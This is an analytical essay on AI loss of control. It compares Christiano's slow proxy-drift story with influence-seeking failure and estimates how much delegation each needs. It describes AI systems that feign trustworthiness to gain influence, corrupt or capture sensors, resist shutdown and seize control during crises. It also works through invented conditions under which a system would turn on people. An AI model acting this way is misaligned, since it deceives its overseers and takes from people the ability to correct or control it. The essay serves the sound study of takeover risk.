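# How much must be handed to AI before control is lost: slow proxy drift compared with abrupt influence-seeking failure

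## The two failure stories and how to measure what is handed over

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off the AI systems they depend on. For a long time most writing about it assumed that one system would quickly become far more capable than any human and then seize power. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), published *What failure looks like*, an essay that drops this assumption. In the essay, AI improves without a sudden jump, and people use it across the economy and government because it is useful. They still lose control, in one of two ways.

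Part I of Christiano's essay describes slow proxy drift, in which AI systems across society optimise measurable stand-ins for what people want and human control gradually weakens. Part II describes influence-seeking systems, which behave well because it gains them influence and stop when something else would gain them more. Both stories depend on delegation, which raises the questions of how much people must hand to AI before either failure becomes irreversible, and which failure they would be slower to notice. Christiano did not answer these questions, and he gave no share of jobs, list of functions or date for the point of no return.

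Academic writers have since drawn similar contrasts. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" risk, an overt AI takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller connected disruptions add up until they cross critical thresholds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats gradual scenarios as a separate class, which includes the "gradual disempowerment" hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues. These contrasts match Christiano's pair only loosely, because his abrupt failure also needs a long, quiet period in which people come to rely on AI.

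### Slow proxy drift

Christiano starts by comparing two similar-sounding tasks, persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping him decide has no comparable measure of success, so it requires understanding what would make the outcome good. Machine learning builds software by trial and error against a numerical score, so it makes persuasion far easier but helps much less with the other task.

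Many goals are hard to measure, so institutions often track a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Reported crime is a proxy for actual crime, and police can reduce the first without reducing the second. Similarly, a person can grow richer on paper without gaining real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue proxies, and AI strengthens that tendency.

At first this works well. Profit tracks value to customers closely enough, complaints track bad policing closely enough, and people do get richer. Under heavy optimisation, the proxies stop tracking the goals. The easiest way to raise profit becomes manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the easiest way to lower complaints becomes hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors still own their shares and still try to achieve something with the money, but their advisers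 are good at convincing them that they have succeeded.

People notice some of this and patch it by improving the measure or forbidding the worst abuse. Christiano expects the patches to hold for a while, until the whole arrangement grows too complex for unaided human reasoning. Patching then also has to proceed by trial and error against some measure, so it can have the same fault as the system it is meant to repair. For instance, an automated auditor might score well by reassuring the committee that reads its reports. Eventually, large attempts at reform run into the combined effect of millions of systems that each pursue a simple target.

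No single day marks the loss of control. States that slow their adoption of AI fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, because the process resembles corporate lobbying or any organisation whose agents pursue their own interests. Humans may keep their titles and property while losing the ability to change where society is heading.

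The proxy-drift argument depends mostly on the claim that correction becomes too complex for people. If people kept some way of judging outcomes that did not itself rely on proxies, AI could do a very large share of society's work and the drift would stay correctable. Christiano gives a plausible mechanism for why people would lose this ability, but he does not show at what point they would lose it.

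### Influence-seeking systems

The other story begins in training, which tries enormous numbers of small variations in how a system processes information and keeps the ones that score well. If one variation produces a system that seeks influence, meaning money, users, computing power or permissions, and the system understands its situation well enough to predict that high scores lead to influence, it will score well. A system that simply does the task will also score well, so the score cannot be used to tell the two apart.

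Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and gave a reason on each side. Influence helps with a wide variety of goals, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target, so influence-seekers may be the more common result. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system may settle into roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from acting strategically. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even after a determined effort to prevent it.

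Screening offers limited protection, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares the defences to an immune system. They work only while the defenders understand the situation better than the influence-seeking systems do. Once AI systems out-think people, the defences must be AI systems too, and training can also make those seek influence.

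Influence-seeking systems benefit from behaving well for a long time, so they provide useful services and offer sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company takes the money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. People understand the danger in general terms but cannot tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive. They may wait for a clear warning shot, meaning a small or medium accident that reveals the larger danger while there is still time to respond. Christiano warns that a society that is good at stopping small failures early may never have a medium-sized one.

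The break comes when society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems cease to behave as intended at about the same time. Christiano gives no formula, but the reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Let C be the influence a system can expect if it keeps cooperating, A the influence it would have after a collapse from which humans do not recover, and p the chance that they do not recover. If a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing, turning on humans pays when

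pA > C.

Handing more to AI raises p, but it can also raise C, because a system that people trust with more has more to lose. These two effects work against each other, and Christiano's story holds only if the rise in p eventually outweighs the rise in C.

He expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible and because the shock could set off the cascade. A few systems fail, the disruption pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, those fail too, and frightened people make it worse. None of this requires the systems to conspire. People can rebuild after an ordinary industrial accident, but here the influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

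In another, bloodless version, a general gives an order to a largely automated army and nothing happens. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in an exchange with Christiano that readers who took either story as gentle had misread it, because by then any army that matters would consist of machines.

### Two ways for a goal to go wrong

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. It can arise in two places, and each of Christiano's two stories depends mainly on a different one.

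Suppose developers train a police system to lower reported crime. If it learns exactly that goal, it may discourage victims from reporting. Researchers call this outer misalignment, where the training worked but the goal was bad, and it drives slow proxy drift. The system might instead learn a goal the developers never wrote down, such as staying in operation, and lower reported crime because systems that do so stay in operation. This is inner misalignment, and it drives influence-seeking failure. A better measure of crime would help with outer misalignment, but with inner misalignment it would only change how the system has to behave to stay in operation.

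The two systems may look identical from outside for years. Christiano saw no clear distinction between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. But the two failures suggest different outcomes for people. Unlike a system with an unrelated goal, one that pursues something close to what people asked for has some reason to leave them alive and fairly comfortable.

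### How likely researchers thought each story

The one survey that put the two stories side by side is old. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021, reports answers collected in 2020 from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers approached. They had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and then divide the probability among possible causes. The mean answers were:

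| Cause, given that a catastrophe happened | Mean probability |
| --- | --- |
| Part I, slow proxy drift | 18% |
| Part II, influence-seeking systems | 16% |
| A single system that suddenly becomes superintelligent | 16% |
| War and misuse together | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The two stories cannot be ranked from these figures. Individual answers typically differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario, which is far more than the gap of two points. Respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The two options also had different criteria. Slow drift counted if humans permanently lost some influence over the future, whereas the influence-seeking option required extinction or the loss of all influence. Any future that contained both was counted under influence-seeking.

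The numbers also appear inconsistent. The published write-up puts the mean for each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse together should total at least 30%, not 26%. Respondents could skip scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour, which may explain part of the mismatch. The survey team told readers to treat the results only as signposts.

Nobody seems to have asked the same question since. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), respondents most often described disaster as a takeover by unaligned AI, while some stressed gradual disempowerment and the collapse of institutions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds in late 2025. Under business as usual, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities"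 a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, the highest among the five risks they rated most severe. But that category mixes misuse, misalignment and accident, and "catastrophic" starts at about a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses, from which a society could recover. The result therefore shows how worried experts are, but gives almost no evidence about which route to irreversible loss they expect.

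Christiano's own view has moved a long way from the slow stories. In September 2026, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He had in mind a rapid acceleration, once AI can do AI research by itself, that ends in catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%. (In ratio terms 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so the two statements may not conflict.)

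Christiano's 2019 essay already included the caveat that broad deployment becomes less and less likely as progress gets faster, and that the same basic problems would then play out inside an AI laboratory. In that case, people might hand over very little of the economy but a great deal of the laboratory's work. A single percentage would therefore be too coarse a measure of how much has been handed over.

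### Delegation depth

Delegation depth means how much people have handed to AI, judged on four things together: breadth, authority, criticality and reversibility.

Breadth is the share of society's tasks that AI performs. By this measure, an office where software drafts one letter in ten has delegated less than one where it drafts nine in ten.

Authority is how much of a decision is left to the AI. With a bank loan, for example, the software may give a score to a loan officer, who makes the decision. It may make the decision itself, with an officer able to overturn it before the money goes out. Or it may approve the loan and pay out the money without anyone reviewing it.

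Criticality is how much else stops working if the function fails. People can pick their own songs when a music app stops recommending them, but when card payments go down, shops, petrol stations and pharmacies all have trouble within the hour.

Reversibility is how quickly and cheaply people could take the function back. The less reversible the handover, the greater its depth. A driver who knows the city can switch off the navigation and carry on, but a delivery firm whose drivers have only ever followed the screen would face weeks of slow, expensive deliveries while they learned the streets.

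None of the work discussed so far measures delegation depth. The scale is a device for this comparison. It has no units, agreed weights or validation, and two careful people could place the same country differently on it. In the most similar framework, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research recommend that policymakers look at three features of any AI system: the setting in which it operates, its means of affecting the world, and the permissions people have given it. Permissions correspond roughly to authority, and a high-stakes setting to criticality. But their framework is for deciding how to deploy a given system, and it has no counterpart to breadth, which applies only to a society.

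Adding the four parts into one number would hide differences that the comparison needs. Spell-checking software has enormous breadth but almost no authority or criticality. An automatic controller that balances a national power grid does one narrow job, but it has full authority over that job and nearly everything else depends on it. Calling either of them "deeper" means very little without saying in which respect.

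### Three moments that are easy to confuse

The question of when a failure becomes irreversible is also ambiguous. The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control. Harm can begin long before that moment, and people may not notice that they have lost control until long after it.

Official definitions disagree on whether loss of control means there is no clear path back. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires this, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily do so. Their own classification places events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, which separates a serious accident from a permanent loss. It excludes gradual disempowerment as too uncertain, so it covers the abrupt story much better than the slow one.

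*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the separation in probabilities. A severe catastrophe may leave recovery possible, and permanent loss of human agency may come with no acute catastrophe at all. The total risk is therefore a sum:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. Backup generators and emergency plans raise Q. They do nothing for the last term, which is where slow drift sits. A government that judged its safety by how well it could recover from a disaster would be checking one half of the sum.

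Christiano's two stories place the three moments differently.

| Moment | Slow proxy drift | Influence-seeking failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm begins | Early, perhaps while AI still only advises | With scattered accidents, or not until the final break |
| Point of no return | When people can no longer correct the proxies by their own judgement | When people can neither survive a correlated failure nor reduce their dependence in time |
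| Control is visibly gone | Possibly never | During the cascade, or when an order goes unanswered |

In the middle entry for influence-seeking failure, the point of no return comes when the AI systems act, or when they could stop society from rebuilding its manual backups. This is slightly later than the moment when society could no longer survive a correlated failure, because a country in that position could still rebuild its backups before anything broke. Stix and colleagues call a similar condition a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something sets it off. They think a society might stay in that condition without disaster by using emergency plans, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. In Christiano's account, vulnerability and disaster are close together, because recovery first becomes impossible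 at about the same time as AI systems begin to benefit from turning on humans.

The answer depends on which moment is chosen. Suppose a country automates its police in stages. First, software suggests where to patrol in order to lower reported crime. Later it assigns the officers, though commanders can overrule it. Then it takes over complaints and compiles the statistics ministers use to judge the force. Finally, the force dismisses its human dispatchers and analysts.

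If the software drifts toward its proxy, harm can start at the first stage, when it sends patrols wherever reports are easiest to reduce and victims elsewhere stop calling. Once the software also compiles the statistics, evidence of the harm passes through the system that causes it. The country can still recover by putting people back in the complaints office, unless its courts, ministries and newspapers have also been handed to AI. Drift can therefore do damage even when the handover is shallow, but it seems to become permanent only if the handover extends across many institutions.

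If the software is influence-seeking, the early stages may bring excellent policing and no harm. Harm begins when it ignores an order after the dispatchers have left. Drift therefore needs less delegation to cause its first harm, but more to cause a visible loss of control, because a drifting system would still be producing good crime figures at the level of delegation where an influence-seeking one disobeys.

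The country could instead hand over the power grid and military communications completely, keep no manual fallback, and leave everything else to people. Drift would then have little effect, since journalists, judges and voters would still form their own views of how things are going. But influence-seeking controllers could cause a collapse from which the country might not recover, even if AI did perhaps one task in a hundred. To reach the point of no return, the influence-seeking failure needs far less breadth than drift but far more authority and criticality in the few places where AI is used.

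## The case that slow drift needs less delegation

Anyone who expects AI systems to seize power has to explain how they would out-hack, outfight or out-argue people trying to stop them. Slow proxy drift needs no such explanation, because people hand over the power themselves, one useful task at a time. Drift requires roughly no ability to seize power, only AI systems good enough to be worth using.

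Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system correctly pursues the goal its operators gave it. The systems don't have to coordinate, because competition already pushes their owners in the same direction. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that delegates some of them.

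Honest help for one person can take power away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another (2025)* describes simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person in a simple grid world while a second person, the bystander, is present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer the first person's goal and help achieve it, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings. When it instead tried to keep that person's options open, the figure was 27%. Neither objective gave the assistant any reason to harm the bystander. These are toy worlds, though, and the large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the objective.

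### Advice can be enough

Drift could begin at the lowest level of authority, where AI only advises. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass the laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them, and even what the existing law is.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, built a mathematical model of how this kind of reliance grows. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. After each round, reliance changes to

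new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Take some invented values, with η fixed at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. Someone who starts by ignoring the adviser follows it slightly more than half the time after ten rounds, and reliance eventually settles at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

An adviser rewarded for the person's approval may gain by building reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds, but never in sessions of fifteen. A safety test using short sessions could therefore pass an adviser that would behave differently over a year. Checking each message for bad advice doesn't solve this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do. Oberman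 finds that a fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, and that wiping the memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes steering that has already happened.

The model is purely theoretical and covers only one person and one adviser. It also leaves out the most reassuring response to advice, learning from it and doing something else. For example, a driver told to turn left might guess there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Following advice also isn't always a loss. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of real chatbot use, counts deference as disempowering only when it has effects such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really the person's own.

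How much delegation slow drift needs also depends on whether informal authority counts. If officials follow an adviser nine times out of ten, the adviser has a great deal of authority, whatever its formal role. Drift through advice may therefore need a lot of delegation in practice, even though it needs very little formal delegation.

### Why optimising a proxy harms the goal

Schools taught to the test long before they had AI. Clarke (2020) notes in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that American police forces under-reported crime to improve their figures in CompStat, a tracking system. Chasing a proxy might not always do more harm than good, since a rough measure may be better than none.

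*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete goal eventually makes people worse off. In its model, people care about L features of the world and want more of each, but can write only J of them into the AI's goal, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value.

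They proved that if the optimisation settles down, every feature missing from the AI's goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were still above that value, the AI could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in its goal, and score higher, so it could not yet have reached its best score.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two into its goal. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever features the designers choose to measure. The initial rise fits the early period in Christiano's story, when the proxies work and people really are better off.

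Harm can also begin with the very first task people hand over. Suppose a police force has 10 units of effort to divide between preventing crime (x) and discouraging people from reporting it (y), with

actual crime = 100 − 4x,

reported crime = 100 − 4x − 6y.

The people in charge are mostly honest and choose x = 8 and y = 2. They then give a share s of the effort to an AI system that minimises reported crime. A unit of suppression lowers reported crime by 6 and a unit of prevention lowers it by only 4, so the AI puts its whole share into suppression. People divide the rest in the same proportion as before, which leaves x = 8(1 − s).

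| Share of effort given to AI (s) | Prevention (x) | Suppression (y) | Reported crime | Actual crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 56 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 84 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

Each additional tenth of the effort raises actual crime by 3.2 and lowers reported crime by 1.6, so the harm begins with the first tenth rather than at a later threshold.

That result depends on the invented numbers, though. If a unit of suppression lowered reported crime by 3 instead of 6, the AI would put all its effort into prevention, and full automation would bring actual crime down to 60, which is better than the people managed. Drift requires a way to improve the measure that takes less effort than improving what it measures. In a real police force, some ways of reducing actual crime probably take little effort at first, so the harm might start later than in the table.

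Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large, given a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level chosen in advance. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong.

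Compactness is too weak because the harm also depends on how low each feature of the world can fall. In Neth's example, happiness (x) and beauty (y) count equally, neither can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An AI that maximises only happiness ends up near x = 4.25, y = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), total value rises from 4 to 4.25, so a badly off society could gain from even a crude proxy. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, and proxies can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

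Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance. Some feature missing from the goal must be above its floor today, and every achievable world with that feature at its floor must be worse than today's. If so, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition is much easier to believe. The police example meets it, because preventing no crime at all leaves actual crime at 100, compared with 68 at the start, however good the reported figures look.

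(Reported crime is not quite the kind of proxy in the original model, because it isn't one part of what people value. It is a separate quantity that normally moves with it. Neth shows that the first theorem still applies. In the example, call the cut in actual crime a and the cut in reported crime r. The budget becomes a/12 + r/6 = 10, so giving up some of a always frees resources for r.)

All of these results concern the long run. They do not quantify how much optimisation it takes to reach the bad state, so no critical level of delegation follows from them.

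Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can keep gaining if they revise the proxy often enough to track whatever currently matters most. This works only if the AI wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the revisions. Neth replies that to choose the right revision, people would have to measure the things they couldn't measure in the first place. A more modest plan is to stop whenever things get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. But in the police example, even the measured direction is wrong, so a minister who saw only reported crime would count each handover as a success and approve the next one.

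Adding more measures may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment (2026)* extends the same model to an AI that cares about every feature people care about, and finds conditions under which the AI's goal can still lead to catastrophe. This shows that such goals can exist, but leaves open whether training would often produce them.

Still, a minister who ran an independent survey of crime victims would see the problem, and in the example could then return to s = 0, which would bring actual crime back down to 68. The proxy models explain why delegation can do harm early, but a separate argument is needed to show that the loss of control would be permanent.

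### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason why people might become unable to reverse the handover. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
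3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system can make the others worse, as when companies use their money to shape regulation.
6. If these systems go wrong together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive.

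The fourth claim is close to Christiano's proxy drift. The second half of claim 2, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, adds more to his account. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even rulers who care little about their citizens have reasons to keep them educated and reasonably cooperative. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. Businesses depend on people both to make things and to buy them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

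Nobody has seen a modern society without this dependence, so the evidence has to come from partial cases. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can therefore survive at least some loss of dependence on taxpayers.

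The obvious fixes may also reduce people's control in one area while protecting them in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would still have money, but they would depend on the state for it, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. They would need political influence more than before, but the government would have less reason to respect it. Similarly, a government given the power to protect culture from AI-made propaganda would gain more control over what its citizens read.

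Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if human incomes doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, people's share of total income would fall from 100% to 10%. They could live well but have little say over what the economy was used for. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

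Relative disempowerment is enough for slow drift. Some people might accept it as a fair exchange for comfort, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that its cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself". But they worry that people in that position could no longer steer events, and so would have no reliable way to stop relative disempowerment from becoming absolute.

### How broad the handover has to be

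The objection is that these accounts of slow drift require an enormous amount of delegation. Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose influence because machines become competitive alternatives to them in "almost all societal functions". In Clarke's reading of Part I of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, AI is likewise responsible for a very large share of the economy, and most people are no longer needed to keep it running. Clarke infers this from a later comment and from the essay's examples, in which AI runs companies, policing and legislation. Both accounts involve far more delegation than handing over the power grid and the army, which might be enough for an influence-seeking failure.

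One reply is that the point of no return comes before the end state. In a discussion below Clarke's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished between AI that replaces individual workers and AI that replaces whole institutions. He expected that people could still prevent the failure at the first stage, but that by the second they would probably be far past the point where they could do anything about it. Kulveit and colleagues also give a simplified projection in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before AI has automated every task. Workers would then lose their economic leverage before the handover was complete.

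The order in which tasks are handed to AI also matters. People correct their institutions through a fairly small set of functions, such as official statistics, courts, journalism, the drafting of laws and advice to politicians. AI could take over much of this work while people still drove the lorries and built the houses. Society might then lose its ability to judge how things were going, even though it had delegated only a moderate range of tasks.

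But those drivers and builders would still have leverage. If AI did nine tenths of the work and the last tenth still needed people, a strike by those workers could stop everything. Their bargaining power might even grow as automation spread, which would fit the early rise in wages. A government that still needed human soldiers would also have to keep them loyal. So people could lose their judgement early, through advice and automated measurement, but they would probably keep much of their leverage until machines could do nearly everything that mattered. While they still had it, a scandal or an independent source of information might be enough for them to recover.

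It therefore seems that people would lose control permanently only if they lost this leverage and also handed over most of the institutions that could correct one another. Clarke names five mechanisms that could make the loss permanent, including competitive pressure and the loss of human skills, but does not estimate the level of automation at which they would take hold. Kulveit and colleagues leave it to future research to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

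Their account also depends on AI continuing to improve for as long as people are losing influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual loss of control, including theirs. The assumption may well be true, but badly run institutions can also damage the economy that funds better AI. If that damage stalled progress, drift could stop partway, after a good deal of harm but while people still held enough of the essential jobs to reverse it.

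## The case that influence-seeking failure needs less delegation

Slow drift probably becomes permanent only after people have lost most of their leverage. An influence-seeking system doesn't need to wait that long, because it only has to stop people from taking back control. It might manage that while people still do most of the work, including driving lorries and running the courts.

The argument is that a system pursuing a proxy such as reported satisfaction has to keep the reports good for as long as it exists. If it ever acts openly against people, it must also keep anything bad out of the reports afterwards, which takes a great deal of sophistication. An influence-seeking system has to keep up appearances only until it acts. After that, the reports can be terrible as long as nobody can do anything about them. Other things being equal, it therefore reaches the point of no return sooner.

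Christiano drew the same comparison in a later piece, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Most of it concerns AI systems whose goal is for things to look good. Near the end, he considered a variant in which the AI has some unrelated goal and behaves well in training so that it can use its power later. Such an AI doesn't have to corrupt any sensors, and Christiano expected the failure to come "at a somewhat earlier stage".

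### Four slow scenarios in order

The effect is easier to see across four scenarios, none of which involves a sudden jump in capability. The goals in these scenarios range from fairly close to what people want to unrelated to it.

In Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay, the AI systems pursue many measures at once, such as crime, life satisfaction and wealth. They can hardly do anything terrible without making one of these worse, so the world goes on looking fairly good. People lose control only as the systems' goals slowly come to outweigh their own.

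The main version of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins similarly. AI runs factories, designs weapons and manages investments, and people can judge it only by results. The early problems are obvious. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything there looks fine. Each time, people respond by adding cameras, correcting the audits and penalising the systems for any fraud discovered later.

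These fixes work for a long time. But AI systems also build and run the new sensors, and eventually people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI, whose goal is for nothing ever to cause trouble. Finally the systems hack or destroy the sensors, seize data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano assumed a somewhat harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, so this is not his prediction. People lose control sooner here than in Part I because the measures are easier to fake. Once the systems can capture every important sensor, they no longer have to keep the world in a state that an accurate sensor would report as good.

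Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described systems with a cruder goal in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his Production Web scenario, AI-run companies maximise output and trade with one another until together they can operate without any outside firm. They don't seek human approval, so they have no need to fake anything. As soon as people can no longer stop them, they begin using up drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause.

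Part II, the influence-seeking story, comes earliest of all.

| Scenario | What the systems pursue | What they must be able to do before people lose control for good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part I | Many measures of a good life | Outweigh human goals across society while the measures stay good |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | A world that looks good to human judges | Capture the sensors and keep them captured |
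| Production Web | Output | Stop people from interfering with production |
| Part II | Goals unrelated to what people asked for | Stop people from taking control back, perhaps only during a crisis |

The argument is weakest where it places Part II earlier than the Production Web. In both, the systems only have to stop people from interfering, so something else must explain the earlier date. One possible explanation is that companies devoted to output would lose by wrecking the economy, whereas a system with an unrelated goal might accept a wrecked economy if it controlled what remained. Such a system could strike during a war or an earthquake, when the companies would be trying to keep their factories open.

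A failure that comes sooner does not necessarily need less delegation, because the order of the scenarios concerns how capable the systems have to be. If people delegate more each year as AI improves, the failure that needs less capability will also come at a lower level of delegation. But a government could hold delegation steady while capability rose, and then it could not infer from the order how much delegation was safe.

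### Power people give and power systems take

People may already have given AI systems the power they need for a takeover, or the systems may get it for themselves by hacking, persuasion or better weapons. The more power they get one way, the less they need to get the other way. For example, a system that already runs the data centres does not have to break into them.

At one extreme, a single system in a laboratory takes over the world after people have handed it almost nothing, which would require extraordinary abilities. In slow drift, the other extreme, people hand over everything. Part II falls somewhere between, with systems that start from a strong position but have to take the remaining control themselves.

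So any threshold of delegation for influence-seeking failure applies only to a given level of capability, and it falls as AI becomes more capable. Drift, by contrast, cannot happen until people delegate, although better AI gives them stronger reasons to do so.

It is very unclear how much power an AI would need to take control. Economic reasoning suggests that a challenger needs a large share of the world's resources before it can defeat everyone else, but Adolf Hitler controlled a negligible share in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later. He got there largely because voters, politicians and officers let him have the German state, which suggests how much delegation can make up for a weak starting position.

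During a crisis, AI systems could take control with less delegation because people are less able to stop them. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave the example of a war, which provides cover for strange behaviour and makes it harder for people to notice it and step in. A crisis may also increase delegation. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that during a catastrophe people might voluntarily give AI systems more power, hoping the systems could deal with it.

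### When one system would turn on people

An AI with the power to take over may have no reason to do so. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, analyses how an AI would choose whether to try in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024).

A system can choose whether to attempt a takeover only if several conditions hold. It must be able to make plans, its plans must drive what it does, and it must stick to a plan long enough to finish it. Takeover must be among the plans it considers. Its goals must also concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and help achieve them. A takeover that takes a month would not help a system whose only goal is to deliver a coffee within five minutes.

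Carlsmith then compares the system's favourite plan for taking over with its favourite plan that leaves people in charge. The choice depends on five factors:

- **Non-takeover satisfaction:** how much the system values the best peaceful option.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the world it would have after a successful takeover.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
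- **Success probability:** how likely it thinks the takeover is to work.
- **Failed-takeover aversion:** how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

Without inhibition or a cost of failure, the choice reduces to the earlier condition, pA > C, where p is now the chance that the takeover succeeds.

An invented example shows how this depends on delegation. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the extent to which AI runs, without review, the functions people would need in order to regain control. Suppose a takeover has to do two things, seize those functions and blind whatever monitors them, and that each works with probability d, independently of the other. The chance that both work is d². Suppose also that continued good behaviour (C) is worth 0.3 of what a successful takeover would bring (A). The system turns when

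d² > 0.3, or d > 0.55.

Now suppose a war doubles the chance of success. The condition becomes

2d² > 0.3, or d > 0.39.

At d = 0.45, the system would behave perfectly while conditions stayed calm, then act against people in the first crisis of this size, even though nobody had delegated anything more to it. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that the level of delegation was safe.

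Putting the two missing factors back raises the threshold. Let I be the cost of overcoming the system's inhibitions and F the cost of failing, with both measured as shares of the gain. The system turns when

p(1 − I) − (1 − p)F > 0.3.

| Assumption | Threshold in calm times | Threshold in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No inhibition, no cost of failure | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Inhibition costs 0.2 of the gain | 0.61 | 0.43 |
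| Failure costs 0.5 of the gain | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.55 |

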